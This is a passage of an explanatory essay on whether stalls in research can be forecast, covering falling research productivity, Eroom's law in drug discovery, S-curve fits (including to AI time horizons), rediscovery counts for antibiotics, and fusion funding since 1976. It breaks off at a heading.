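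This calculation assumes that productivity falls at a fixed rate over time. If ideas get harder to find because people have already found the easier ones, productivity should instead fall as progress accumulates. Once effort levels off, progress slows, and so does the fall in productivity. Growth would then take about 19 years to halve (13 divided by the natural logarithm of 2), and the next halving would take about 38 years.

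If productivity declines with calendar time and effort stays constant, output in the example would approach a ceiling roughly 45% above today's level. If the decline instead depends on progress made, output would keep rising without limit, but more and more slowly. Both versions fit the past equally well as long as growth has been steady, so a forecaster cannot use the productivity trend to determine whether a ceiling exists.

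Corn is a mild version of the second case. In Clancy's simplified account, American agricultural research stayed roughly constant between 1980 and 2008, while corn yields rose by a fairly steady 1.5 bushels per acre each year, from roughly 100 bushels to 150. The annual growth rate therefore fell from 1.5% to 1.0%, as the formula predicts, but this was not a stall, because yields still rose by about half.

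A conceptual bottleneck is different from low research productivity. In the equation, doubling the number of researchers always doubles growth, however low their productivity is. At a bottleneck, doubling them would achieve almost nothing. Someone looking for a bottleneck should therefore ask how much the last large increase in effort achieved, rather than whether average productivity has fallen.

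The extra research effort clearly helped sustain Moore's law. A forecaster who took the falling productivity of chip research as a sign of an approaching stall would have been wrong for most of fifty years. Few specialists now expect the doublings to continue at the old pace, but productivity had been falling for half a century, so the decline was very little help in predicting when they would slow.

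The cause of the trend is also uncertain. *Below the Surface* (Sobkowicz, 2026) lists the 41-fold fall among the signs that science is less healthy than its growing output suggests, and gives two possible explanations for such signs. There may be less left to find, or it may take more work to reach the frontier. The economist Benjamin Jones has argued for the second, which he calls the burden of knowledge: each generation has more to learn before it can add anything, so researchers start later, specialise more narrowly and work in larger teams. If Jones is right, a field's research productivity could fall even with plenty left to discover.

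### Disputes over the count

Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a short notice of an early version of the paper, asked why steady percentage growth should be the benchmark. By the other obvious standard, steady absolute gains from steady effort, corn research was doing fine. Bloom and colleagues chose percentages because, in standard growth models, steady percentage growth in technology produces steady percentage growth in income per person. That is a good reason if the question is about living standards, but for forecasting a stall, absolute gains seem at least as relevant, because a plateau means that the gains have stopped.

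Alexey Guzey and Eigil Rischel object that progress comes mainly from new kinds of technology, as when cars replaced horses, so measuring one technology at a time misses it. If this fully explained the measured decline, broader measures should show steady research productivity, because researchers would keep moving from mature technologies to new ones. Bloom and colleagues tried broader measures, including years of life saved, which reflect antibiotics, chemotherapy and later treatments, and companies' sales and market value, which can grow through any invention. These measures also show falling productivity, and other economists have found the same for companies in China and Germany. Sales are a rough proxy, though, since a company can also grow by entering a larger market.

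Total factor productivity is also an imperfect measure of research output. The economist Dietrich Vollrath attributes much of its slower growth in the United States since 2000 to changes that have little to do with invention, such as people spending more on services and moving house less often. *Is Our Research Productivity in Decline?* (Shkliarevsky, 2022) reports that Guzey's answer to whether research productivity is falling is "We don't really know."

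Even if growth had not slowed at all, the 23-fold rise in research effort would still imply a 23-fold fall in productivity, compared with the estimated 41-fold fall. The early count of researchers is probably a weaker point in the estimate. If much of the invention of the 1930s took place in workshops that never reported a research budget, part of the measured rise in effort only reflects more research being recorded. That could shrink the estimated fall considerably, but it is less of a problem for cases such as Moore's law, which start in the 1970s.

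### Eroom's law

In 2012 Jack Scannell, then a drug-industry analyst, and three co-authors named a trend in drug discovery "Eroom's law" (Moore's law backwards). From 1950, the number of new drugs US regulators approved per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending halved about every nine years, which amounts to a roughly hundredfold fall over sixty years.

Meanwhile, according to the trade magazine Drug Target Review, DNA sequencing became about ten billion times more efficient, and X-ray crystallography, which reveals the shapes of molecules, became about ten thousand times more efficient.

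The ratio divides a count of drugs by dollars, so it differs slightly from the one Bloom and colleagues use. Scientists' pay has risen faster than prices. If real wages quadrupled, as in Clancy's example, a hundredfold fall per dollar would still be a 25-fold fall per effective researcher. The meaning of an approval has also changed since the 1960s, and a few drugs are worth vastly more than the rest. Scannell acknowledges these problems in *Eroom’s Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, and calls some of the long-run data a "Frankenstein's monster" of datasets stitched together. Measures that avoid counting drugs give a similar picture, at least for later years. In the early 1960s, the industry's profits were about twice its research spending, but by the early 2020s it spent more on research than it made in profit.

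The 2012 paper proposed four causes:

- *The "better than the Beatles" problem.* Good drugs become cheap when their patents expire, and they work as well as before. A new drug has to beat them, much as a new band would struggle if everyone could have the Beatles' records for almost nothing. Generic drugs rose from about a third of US prescriptions in 1994 to over 90%.
- *The "cautious regulator" problem.* After the thalidomide disaster, Congress tightened the rules in 1962. Each later scandal added requirements, and regulators have seldom relaxed them.
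- *The "throw money at it" tendency.* Returns were so good for so long that companies answered most problems with more staff and bigger budgets.
- *The "basic research–brute force" bias.* Companies overestimated how much molecular biology, and machines that test huge libraries of compounds, would raise the odds that a drug works in people.

The causes lead to different forecasts. A cautious regulator is an external constraint. The Beatles problem, in which new drugs must improve on good older ones, resembles a field finishing its work one disease at a time: companies had launched nearly all of today's antibiotics by 1970 and nearly all antidepressants by the early 1990s. Wasteful spending would end when returns fell. Only the last cause, the misplaced faith in brute force, looks like a conceptual bottleneck. The hundredfold total decline is not enough to tell how much each cause contributed.

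### After 2010

The trend broke around 2010. Regulators had approved some 20 to 30 new drugs a year for decades, and by the early 2020s the number had roughly doubled. A 2020 analysis by Michael Ringel and colleagues also found a modest rise in drugs per dollar. Part of the gain came from drugs for rare diseases, which fewer patients can take.

Scannell has since described the break more cautiously. In *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*, a recent interview with Lubroth, he said that drugs per billion dollars had "bumped around flat" since 2010. He thinks the four causes are broadly right for the years before 2010, though he would now blame society's lower tolerance of risk rather than regulators in particular. He also thinks returns on drug research have probably been below the cost of capital in recent years, though the new weight-loss drugs may have raised them slightly.

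Other recent figures also suggest a levelling-off and no real recovery. *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies* (Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues, 2025) followed 2,092 drug candidates that 18 large companies tested in people between 2006 and 2022, of which regulators approved 274. The average success rate per company was 14.3%, ranging from 8% to 23% (pooling all the candidates gives 13.1%). Earlier studies put the rate at 10.4% for 2003–2011 and 7.9% for 2011–2020, but they used different samples and methods, so the 14.3% is weak evidence of improvement. The paper also cites research spending of $6.1 billion per new drug.

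Eroom's law failed as a forecast almost as soon as it was named. If the number of new drugs per research dollar had kept halving every nine years, it would have been less than a third as high in 2025 as in 2010, but it stayed level. Returns on research spending had also been falling since about 2000, which was a good reason to expect companies to cut back and approvals to drop, but approvals rose.

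### Predictive validity

Scannell now puts most weight on the methods companies use to choose drugs. Before testing a compound in people, researchers test it in a model, such as a dish of cells, a mouse with an artificial version of the disease, or a computer simulation. A model has high predictive validity if it ranks compounds in nearly the same order as tests in patients would. About 90% of the drugs that enter human trials fail, though nearly all of them presumably looked good in a model.

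Validity matters so much because useful compounds are rare. Suppose, for illustration, that one candidate in 1,000 works in people, and that a model passes 80% of the good candidates and 5% of the bad. Out of 1,000 candidates, it will pass about 50 bad ones and, on average, 0.8 good ones, so fewer than 2% of those it passes will work. Testing 100 times as many candidates produces 100 times as many of both, and only a human trial can tell them apart. If a better model passed only 0.5% of the bad candidates, about 14% of those it passed would work. In Scannell's calculations, raising the correlation between a model's results and the results in patients by 0.1 can help as much as screening 100 times as many compounds.

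One explanation for why drug research became less productive while its tools improved is that the average quality of the disease models in use kept falling, which cancelled out the gains in speed. Animal models of bacterial infection and high blood pressure predicted human results well, so companies used them to find good drugs. Those drugs are now cheap generics, so few companies have a reason to use the models again. The remaining diseases, such as Alzheimer's and advanced solid cancers, have poor models. A bad model can stay in use for decades, partly because it never leads to an effective drug that would make it redundant.

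Regulation had a similar effect. In the 1950s and 1960s researchers could try compounds on patients after little preparatory work, and according to Drug Target Review they found every major class of antidepressant that way. Tests in patients are an excellent guide to how a drug will work in other patients, but hardly anyone would want to experiment on them so freely again.

The break in 2010 fits this diagnosis fairly well. Modern genetics lets researchers identify patients whose disease comes from a single faulty gene and build good models of that fault. The rise in approvals came largely from such diseases, and genetics has helped much less with common diseases that have many causes. But Scannell worked out most of the theory after the break, so the theory did not predict it. A better test would be to forecast now which diseases will get new drugs by some date, based only on the quality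 of each disease's models.

### Was the bottleneck visible early?

By 1980, the number of new drugs per research dollar had already fallen about tenfold over thirty years. That year Fred Steward and George Wibberley asked in *Nature* what was slowing drug innovation, and in 1982 Miles Weatherall speculated in the same journal about an end to the search for new drugs. Regulators nevertheless kept approving drugs at the usual rate. In 1997, after rapid progress against AIDS, commentators made the opposite mistake and announced a return to the golden age, but productivity kept falling for another thirteen years.

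The cause was harder to see, though there were some signs. One was that tools improved by factors of thousands while output did not respond. By the earlier test of how much extra effort adds to output, this was a strong sign of a bottleneck, since for decades the industry multiplied its spending and got about the same number of new drugs each year. However, the Beatles problem could produce the same pattern without any bottleneck, because the standard each new drug has to meet may have been rising.

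Success rates in human trials were a more specific sign. They stayed about flat for fifty years, although each new technology should have improved the candidates going into trials. A breakdown of the failures by disease would have suggested that the disease models were poor. Success rates reflect research done years earlier, since a drug takes about 14 years to get from first idea to launch, but the industry had decades of data. In 2003 David Horrobin, a researcher who had also run drug companies, argued that the industry had dropped productive methods for less productive ones. By the 1990s a forecaster could probably have identified poor models as the likely bottleneck in particular diseases, but not predicted when genetics would provide a way around it for some of them.

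The problem is also partly one of incentives. A company that pays for a better model gives away much of its value as soon as it publishes early trial results, because competitors can then pursue the same mechanism without having paid for the model. Academics seldom get into leading journals by checking whether an existing mouse model is any good. More money would therefore help if somebody spent it on models, whereas no amount of chemistry would have resolved the problem with Prout's whole-number weights.

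Scannell, who now runs a small drug company, expects artificial intelligence to help most where researchers begin with realistic biology. With poor models, he says, it only "increases the number of wrong answers you can generate per second". He also found that specialists usually know how bad their models are but rarely say so when asked, because they expect to lose their programmes if they do.

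## Estimating how much is left to find

Forecasters have tried to estimate a field's ceiling from past results, because the fall in research productivity does not show whether there is one. One way is to fit a levelling curve to the record of progress and take the value it approaches as the ceiling. Where progress consists of separate finds, such as new species or chemical compounds, they can instead count how often searchers find something already found. Under good conditions, both methods estimate fairly well how far the present way of searching will go, but they have a poor record for whole fields because researchers keep changing how they search.

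### Why early data do not fix a ceiling

The standard levelling curve is the logistic curve, or S-curve, which comes from the study of populations. A population in a limited habitat grows almost exponentially while it is small, adds the most members per year when it reaches half the number the habitat can support, and then slows down. The formula is:

y = K / (1 + ((K − y₀)/y₀) · e^(−rt))

Here y is the measure at time t, y₀ is its starting value, r is the early growth rate and K is the ceiling.

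At any moment the growth rate is r × (1 − y/K). When y is 7, a ceiling of 100 therefore slows growth by 7%, and a ceiling of 1,000 slows it by 0.7%. A forecaster has to detect that difference in data that are usually noisy. With y₀ = 1 and r = 0.5, the curves look like this:

| Time | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 1,000 | No ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 6.9 | 7.3 | 7.4 |
| 10 | 60 | 129 | 148 |

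A measurement of 7.1 at time 4, accurate to within 5%, would fit every ceiling from 100 upwards, as well as growth with no ceiling. By time 10 the curves are far apart, but the lower one has already passed its midpoint. In practice the forecaster also has to estimate r and y₀ from the same data, which makes the ceiling even less certain. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (2021) likewise concludes that S-curves in general often fit past data very well but tend to forecast badly unless the data run from before the inflection point, where growth is fastest, to after it.

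Theodore Modis and Alain Debecker measured the uncertainty in S-curve fits by fitting about 35,000 curves to simulated data. *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits* (Modis, 1994) gives the rule of thumb that if the data cover at least half of the curve and each point is accurate to within 10%, the estimated ceiling will be within 20% of the true one, with 90% confidence. But a forecaster cannot know that the data cover half of the curve without already knowing the ceiling. The simulated data were also generated from logistic curves, which real progress may not follow.

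According to *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves* (Modis, 2007), fitting programs make the curve flatten as early and as low as the data allow. S-curves should therefore predict false plateaus more often than they miss real ones. To compensate, Modis runs several fits with different weights and keeps the highest ceiling.

Modis's best-known forecast was too low. *Statistical Framework* (2024) reports that a logistic curve fitted the number of American Nobel laureates from 1901 to 1987 extremely well and predicted a declining number of new ones, with a total of about 235 by the end of 2002. The actual total was 270. Modis puts the shortfall at 18% and says this was within the expected error. That is a fair defence of the method's stated accuracy, but the error was large enough that the method predicted a decline when the rise was continuing.

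### A curve fitted to AI progress

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of software task that a system completes half the time, based on how long the task would take a skilled person. It calls this length the system's time horizon, and fits an exponential curve to time horizons over time. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) instead fitted a logistic curve to the leading systems up to November 2025 and found that the inflection point had already passed, on 6 June 2025.

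A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at its inflection point. GPT-5, which OpenAI released two months after the inflection date in Ge and colleagues' fit, had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, so the fit implied a ceiling of roughly four hours. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos to its plot and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The plot still showed exponential growth when it ended that month, according to Nguyen and Fithian (2026) in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Ge and colleagues had presented their curve as a plausible alternative rather than a rigorous forecast, but as a forecast of a plateau, it proved wrong within months.

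The logistic curve had looked much better than the exponential on past data, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340. But Ge and colleagues fitted it to minimise errors in hours, so the few latest systems, which had by far the longest horizons, largely determined its shape. METR minimised errors in the logarithm of the horizon, which gives a system with a horizon of seconds as much influence as one with a horizon of hours. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the comparison unfair. They also fitted a second model to the same record, with one S-curve for basic ability and another for reasoning, and in that model the inflection point for reasoning falls in June 2026. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains why such fits are generally unreliable. With only the left side of the curve, small differences in the data can produce "wildly different asymptotes",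 or ceilings.

The shape of a curve also depends on the units. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI systems. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. On an uneven scale like this, steady improvement in ability could look like a spurt or a plateau.

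### Do technologies follow S-curves at all?

A levelling curve is evidence of a ceiling only if the technology is following an S-curve. In a 2005 study of 14 technologies in four markets, the marketing researchers Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis tested whether technologies do this. Performance usually rose in sharp steps separated by long periods without improvement, which contradicted the idea of a single S-curve.

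Sood, James and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, turned this pattern into a forecasting model called Step And Wait. They compared it with eight other models on 804 technology-years of data, covering 25 technologies in six markets. Step And Wait predicted better than the traditional methods, including the S-shaped Bass and Gompertz curves. Neither Moore's law nor Kryder's law, its equivalent for magnetic storage, held for all the technologies even within one market, so steady exponential growth was not a general rule either.

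They also found that technologies with long average waits continued to have large steps. A long plateau may therefore be normal for a technology and only weak evidence that it is finished, so a forecaster should compare the plateau with the technology's earlier waits before treating it as a warning. The data come from commercial products, though, and companies sometimes delay launches for business reasons, so the timing of some steps may reflect launches rather than discoveries.

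### Forecasts that Moore's law was ending

Moore's law has probably attracted more forecasts of its end than any other trend in technology. Chipmakers print circuits by shining light through a mask onto silicon, a process called optical lithography, and many forecasters expected the wavelength of the light to set the limit. Semiconductor Engineering's *Favorite Forecast Fallacies* mentions a forecast of the end of optical lithography in 1977. The industry was still using it nearly forty years later.

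In a 1995 paper, the economist Rebecca Henderson traced this long survival to unexpected improvements in lenses and other components, and to changes in what chipmakers needed and could do. Engineers had correctly calculated the limits of the equipment they had in mind, but later equipment had different limits.

A column from about 1997, *limits of computing*, shows how firm such a limit can seem. It said that the laws of optics require light with a wavelength no greater than the smallest feature, and that ultraviolet lasers with some optical tricks would work down to about 0.1 micron (a ten-thousandth of a millimetre). Engineers later used light of 0.193 microns to print lines about 0.04 microns wide, partly by putting water between the lens and the silicon. They made still finer patterns by exposing the same layer several times. Mass production with light of a much shorter wavelength began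 only in 2019.

Optimists about Moore's law had the better record during the 1990s. In 1995, when an Intel Pentium processor held nearly 5 million transistors, Gordon Moore concluded that the trend was "not going to stop soon", according to the Computer History Museum's *1965*. Chips later passed a billion transistors. But Moore also warned, in *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*, that staying on the same slope "doesn't get any easier". Public discussion of the law's end picked up in the late 1990s and never stopped, and The Chip Letter's *Moore on Moore* quotes Intel's Mark Bohr as saying that the end is "always 10 years away".

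The closest forecast came from the industry's own roadmap. According to A Medley of Potpourri's *moores law* (2014), a copy of an encyclopedia article, the roadmap predicted in 2010 that transistor counts would double only every three years from the end of 2013. In 2015 Intel's chief executive said that the company's doublings were taking closer to two and a half years than two. The roadmap had overstated the slowdown but got its direction and approximate date right, about three years ahead. Its compilers had an advantage over forecasters who fitted curves to past data because they knew what equipment the industry was planning to build.

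Most of the other forecasts are hard to score because people have repeatedly redefined "Moore's law". IEEE Spectrum's *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* describes several of these changes. Moore predicted a doubling every year in 1965, then replaced this with a doubling every two years in 1975. Processor clock speeds stopped rising quickly in about 2005, which anyone who measured progress by speed would have called a plateau, but the number of transistors kept climbing. IEEE Spectrum also describes the law as a self-fulfilling prophecy, because companies worked to keep up with it for fear of falling behind their competitors. A curve fitted to such a trend therefore partly measures how determined the companies were and how much they were willing to spend, which may change for reasons unrelated to physics.

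### Counting rediscoveries

A butterfly collector in a valley will at first find a new species almost every day, but later most of the catch will be familiar. The share of familiar finds gives information about the species still unseen. Unlike a fitted curve, this share does not depend on how many people were searching each year.

The mathematicians Alan Turing and I. J. Good worked out the basic estimate during their wartime codebreaking, and Good published it in 1953. Let n be the number of finds so far and f1 the number of kinds found exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next find is new is

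f1 / n

This is because a find taken out of the collection would be new to the rest only if no other find was of the same kind, which is true of f1 of the n finds.

The statistician Anne Chao proposed an estimate in 1984 of how many kinds remain unseen. It also uses f2, the number of kinds found exactly twice:

f1² / (2 × f2)

Suppose a laboratory has isolated antibiotics from soil 500 times, and that 40 compounds have turned up exactly once and 25 exactly twice. The chance that the next find is new is 40/500, or 8%, so the laboratory can expect to isolate about 12 antibiotics for each new one. The estimated number of unseen compounds is 40²/(2 × 25), or 32.

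Chao's formula is exact, on average, if all the compounds are equally common and the finds are random. If there are S compounds and each turns up λ times on average, the Poisson distribution gives S·λᵏ·e^(−λ)/k! as the expected number found k times. Putting the expected numbers found once and twice into Chao's formula gives S·e^(−λ), which is the expected number never found. If the compounds in the example were equally common, λ would be 1.25 and S about 112, which implies only about 140 finds. The laboratory has 500, so some compounds must be much more common than others. The formula then gives a minimum, and the true number could be far larger than 32, because even a thousand extremely rare compounds would hardly affect the numbers found once or twice.

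A laboratory can use the chance that the next find is new to predict what its next year of work will yield, and estimates of that chance are often fairly reliable. Judging whether a field is exhausted requires knowing how many finds remain unseen, and rediscovery counts provide only a lower limit on that number.

### Antibiotics from soil bacteria

Selman Waksman's laboratory at Rutgers University made the search for antibiotics routine in the 1940s. Researchers grew soil bacteria on a plate alongside a harmful microbe and looked for a clear zone where the microbe had not grown. This method led to the discovery of streptomycin in 1943, from the soil bacterium *Streptomyces*, and companies used it to find one class of antibiotics after another for about two decades.

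Companies screening soil bacteria for antibiotics also kept finding the same compounds. Richard Baltz, a microbiologist who worked on antibiotics in industry, estimated that about one in ten soil actinomycetes (the group of bacteria that includes *Streptomyces*) makes streptothricin, an early antibiotic too toxic for general use. About one in a hundred makes streptomycin, and only about one in ten million makes daptomycin, which reached the market in 2003. A company screening a few thousand strains would find the common compounds repeatedly and almost certainly miss the rare ones. The rising rate of rediscovery was a useful early sign of a stall, because a company can keep up its output for a while by screening more strains, even as the chance that each strain yields something new falls.

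In 2001, Milind Watve and colleagues estimated how many antibiotics the genus *Streptomyces* can make. The yearly number of new antimicrobial compounds had grown almost exponentially for about twenty years, peaked in the 1970s, and dropped sharply in the late 1980s and 1990s. The cumulative curve was much flatter than a logistic one, which counted against the simple explanation that the supply was running out. They fitted a model which assumed that one year's success encourages the next year's screening, and that the chance of finding something new depends on the fraction still undiscovered. From this they estimated a total on the order of 100,000 compounds, of which researchers had found only a tiny fraction. They attributed the decline to falling screening effort. They predicted that discoveries would stop within one to two decades if the trend continued, but would not decline for several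 decades if companies kept screening at a constant rate.

Their estimate of the total is plausible. In 2002 geneticists published the genome of *Streptomyces coelicolor*, a species that laboratories had studied for decades, and found more than twenty groups of genes that seemed able to make specialised compounds, most of them unknown to chemists. The model's explanation of the decline is weaker because it treats every undiscovered compound as equally easy to find. Baltz's figures suggest that most of the remaining compounds were much rarer, in which case constant effort would have produced fewer and fewer. In the model, companies also cut their screening because it was succeeding less, so the fall in effort was partly a result of the rediscovery problem, although poor profits from antibiotics also drove companies away.

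Counting compounds may also exaggerate progress if many new ones are small variations on old ones. In 2017, Cameron Pye and colleagues took about 40,000 compounds from microbes and sea creatures, published between 1941 and 2015, and compared the structure of each with those published before it. The number discovered had risen considerably, but most recent ones resembled something already known, and they concluded that the range of basic structures readily accessible from nature is limited. However, chemists were still finding appreciable numbers of compounds with structures unlike any already known.

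Many of the most original antibiotics have come from changes to the search:

- *Bacteria that would not grow in a laboratory.* Only about 1% of soil bacteria grow on an ordinary plate. Kim Lewis, Slava Epstein and their colleagues put single cells in a device that they buried back in the soil, where many more of them grew. In 2015 they reported teixobactin, which kills bacteria by binding to building blocks of the cell wall.
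- *Slower growth.* In 2025 a team led by Gerry Wright at McMaster University reported lariocidin, from soil out of a garden in Hamilton, Ontario. They had let the bacteria grow for about a year, so that slow-growing species had a chance to appear.
- *Familiar bacteria examined differently.* Also in 2025, chemists in Britain and Australia found a powerful antibiotic in *Streptomyces coelicolor* itself. It was an intermediate stage in the production of a compound already known from that species, and nobody had tested it before.
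- *Computer searches of genetic data.* In 2024 a team including César de la Fuente used machine learning to predict nearly 900,000 antimicrobial peptides (short chains of amino acids) from the genes of microbes around the world. They made 100 of them, and 79 were active in laboratory tests.

Developing a new compound into a medicine takes a long time, and teixobactin had not reached the market a decade after its discovery. But the plateau in soil screening was a limit of the method. A forecaster in 1970 would have been right to predict few new classes of antibiotics from growing soil bacteria on plates, but wrong to predict that soil bacteria had few new antibiotics left. The forecaster could not have detected that error from the rediscovery counts, which were consistent with both predictions.

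### When the method changes

Curve fits and rediscovery counts share this weakness because both rely on past searches, which were limited by what the searchers were able to find. The counts of compounds found once and twice include only those from bacteria that grow on a plate, and the ceiling of a fitted curve reflects the methods in use when the data were collected. A new method can make far more available to find, and neither technique can predict when one will arrive.

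In a well-known example, the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted in 1956 that American oil production would peak between 1965 and 1970. He based the ceiling on geologists' estimates of the total amount of recoverable oil, not on the production curve. Production peaked in 1970 and then fell for decades, and his forecast became famous for its accuracy. Then companies combined horizontal drilling with hydraulic fracturing, which releases oil from shale, and in 2018 production passed the 1970 peak. Hubbert had been right about the oil that companies could extract with the methods of his time.

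Modis has an answer to this objection. When marketers asked him what would happen to his sales forecasts if a competitor launched a powerful new product, he asked how often that had happened during the years covered by the data. They always said "many times", so he told them the forecast already allowed for it. This argument is sound for frequent, fairly small events, but it works less well for the arrival of a new method, which may have happened only once or twice in the record, or never.

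Ge and colleagues prove that if progress is the product of several S-curves that start one after another, it keeps growing roughly exponentially until the last one levels off. In that case, a forecaster who fits a curve to a single method will predict a ceiling, while one who fits a curve to the whole sequence will predict continued growth. Which forecast is right depends on whether another method is coming, and Ge and colleagues say that only knowledge of the field can answer that.

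Some forecasts avoid the problem by making it a condition of the forecast. In *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025) fitted a sum of S-curves to the yearly totals of notable AI systems since the 1950s and of AI papers since 2008. They concluded that the current wave was growing fastest in about 2024 and would fade around 2035–2040 if no fundamental innovation arrived. Counts of systems and papers measure activity more than ability. Even with a better measure, the forecast would be useful only with a probability that such an innovation will arrive before 2035, which cannot be estimated from the curve.

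## Separating lack of money from lack of ideas: fusion energy

Researchers have been trying to build a fusion power plant since the 1950s, and their best-known measure of progress stopped rising in the mid-1990s. Many of them blame a lack of money, while sceptics point to unsolved engineering problems. Fusion is a good case for comparing these explanations because in 1976 the US government published a plan that forecast how quickly the field would advance at different levels of spending. Actual funding fell far short of the plan, but it is much less certain how much progress full funding would have produced.

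### The triple product and energy gain

A fusion reactor would release energy by joining light atomic nuclei, as the Sun does. The easiest fuel is a mixture of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen. Nuclei repel one another, so the fuel has to be hotter than the centre of the Sun. At that temperature it is a plasma, a gas of electrically charged particles. Most projects hold the plasma in a magnetic field inside a doughnut-shaped machine, usually a Soviet design called the tokamak. Others fire lasers at a tiny fuel capsule, compressing the fuel so fast that some of it fuses before it can fly apart.

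To compare experiments, physicists multiply three quantities:

triple product = n × T × τ

Here n is the density of the plasma, T is its temperature, and τ is the energy confinement time, roughly how long the plasma would take to lose its heat if the heating stopped. A power plant needs a triple product of about 3 × 10²¹, according to *Wendelstein 7-X sets World record for long plasma triple product*, an article from the European fusion research consortium EUROfusion. This figure uses particles per cubic metre for density, thousands of electronvolts (keV) for temperature and seconds for time. One keV is about 11.6 million degrees. For example, a plasma with 10²⁰ particles per cubic metre at 15 keV, or about 170 million degrees, would need a confinement time of two seconds.

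Doubling a plasma's density makes up for halving its confinement time. But Wurzel and Hsu (2025), in *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain*, warn that neither density nor confinement time can make up for a low temperature. In 2018 an American experiment called MagLIF reached a density multiplied by confinement time of 1.1 × 10²¹, higher than the tokamak record in their data, but its temperature was 2.6 keV, too low for much fusion.

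The energy gain, Q, is the fusion energy produced divided by the energy used to heat the fuel. A gain of 1 is scientific breakeven. A power plant would need a higher gain because it also has to run its own magnets or lasers and loses energy when it turns heat into electricity. According to *Congress and the Fusion Energy Sciences Program* (Rowberg, 2000), a history written for members of Congress, the gain would have to be above 10.

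### The record since 1969

Wurzel and Hsu's data show how the best triple product in a tokamak rose:

| Year | Machine | Triple product |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1969 | T-3 (Soviet Union) | 2.0 × 10¹⁶ |
| 1978 | Alcator A (United States) | 2.4 × 10¹⁹ |
| 1984 | Alcator C (United States) | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |
| 1991 | JET (Europe) | 6.1 × 10²⁰ |
| 1995 | TFTR (United States) | 7.9 × 10²⁰ |

The triple product rose about 40,000-fold in 26 years, doubling every 20 months on average, which is faster than Moore's law. Growth slowed from a factor of 1,200 in the first nine years to a factor of 33 in the next seventeen. TFTR, the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor at Princeton, still holds the record in these data, though the paper they come from elsewhere dates TFTR's record plasma to 1996. EUROfusion credits JET, in England, and JT-60U, in Japan, with the highest values. Laboratories calculate the confinement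 time in different ways, which may explain the disagreement.

The highest gain in a tokamak is 0.63, set by JET in October 1997. TFTR's best was 0.28, in 1994. The TFTR plasma with the record triple product had a gain of only 0.16, partly because its temperature was above 40 keV, beyond the range where a higher triple product reliably brings a higher gain.

Other measures kept improving. JET produced 14 megajoules of fusion energy in its record-gain pulse of 1997. By running for longer at a lower gain, it produced 59 megajoules in one pulse in 2021 and 69 megajoules in 2023. In May 2025 Wendelstein 7-X, a German machine with a different magnetic design called a stellarator, held a high triple product for 43 seconds. Power plants will have to run for long periods, so this is real progress, and energy per pulse shows no plateau.

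Laser fusion had a very different history. The National Ignition Facility (NIF) in California is funded mainly through the US nuclear weapons programme. *Historical Perspective on the United States Fusion Program* (Dean, 2004) gave the target for ignition as around 2010. The best gain was 0.01 in 2013 and still only 0.09 in early 2021. NIF reached 0.69 in August 2021, and in December 2022 it became the first fusion experiment to pass breakeven, with a gain of 1.5. In April 2025 it reached 4.13.

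Between November 2013 and April 2025, the laser energy per shot at the National Ignition Facility (NIF) rose only from 1.9 to 2.1 megajoules, while the fusion energy per shot rose about 500-fold. The improvement therefore came mostly from changes to the fuel capsule and the way the laser compresses it, rather than from a bigger laser. A forecaster who declared NIF stuck in 2020 would have raised a false alarm.

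Two new tokamaks should exceed the old records. Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a company in Massachusetts, is building SPARC, and an international partnership is building ITER in France. Wurzel and Hsu project that SPARC will reach a triple product of about 6 × 10²¹ in 2027 and ITER about 7 × 10²¹ in 2039. (Hsu works for an investment firm, Lowercarbon Capital.) SPARC's stronger magnets should let it hold a plasma four times as dense as ITER's, so it should need only about a fifth of the confinement time. Commonwealth raised $1.8 billion in 2021, $863 million in 2025 and another $1 billion in August 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion* (2026). Later that month, Shankland's *Why CFS is confident we'll demonstrate net fusion energy* (2026), on the company's blog, said SPARC would be the next machine to pass breakeven, which implies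 that no tokamak had yet done so.

### The plan of 1976

The Energy Research and Development Administration's *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement Program Plan* (1976) set out five funding paths, which the planners called Logics. Each ended in a demonstration reactor, a plant that would supply electricity and persuade industry to build more. Dean chaired the planning committee.

| Path | Approach | Demonstration reactor | Cost from 1978 (1978 dollars) |
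| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I | Basic research at an arbitrary budget | Possibly never | No total given |
| II | New projects wait for money | 2005 | $16.2 billion |
| III | New projects start when the science justifies them | 1998 | $15.5 billion |
| IV | Many problems in parallel | 1993 | $14.8 billion |
| V | Every reasonable request granted at once | About 1990 | $20.1 billion |

The three middle paths needed different amounts of money each year but cost roughly the same in total, about $15 billion, because a slower programme has to pay for its laboratories for more years.

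The dates also depended on results. Under Logic III, the planners would rate the tokamak's physics and engineering as good, fair or poor in 1979. Even with identical funding, a demonstration reactor might run in 1995 if the ratings were good, but would run in 2005 if they were weaker. Poor ratings would lead to a reassessment with no date, and possibly to no reactor.

Rowberg lists what Congress actually provided. The figures below are in millions of 1978 dollars, converted using his inflation adjustment.

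| Fiscal year | Logic III | Logic II | Actual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1978 | 410 | 303 | 325 |
| 1982 | 755 | 403 | 322 |
| 1985 | 686 | 415 | 273 |
| 1990 | 746 | 613 | 173 |
| 1995 | 1,041 | 600 | 168 |

From 1978 to 1998, the programme received about $4.5 billion in 1978 dollars, or 29% of the Logic III total. In 1980 Congress passed a law that set the goal of a demonstration reactor by 2000, but it never provided the money that the law authorised.

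### What forecasters could have known in 1985 and 1997

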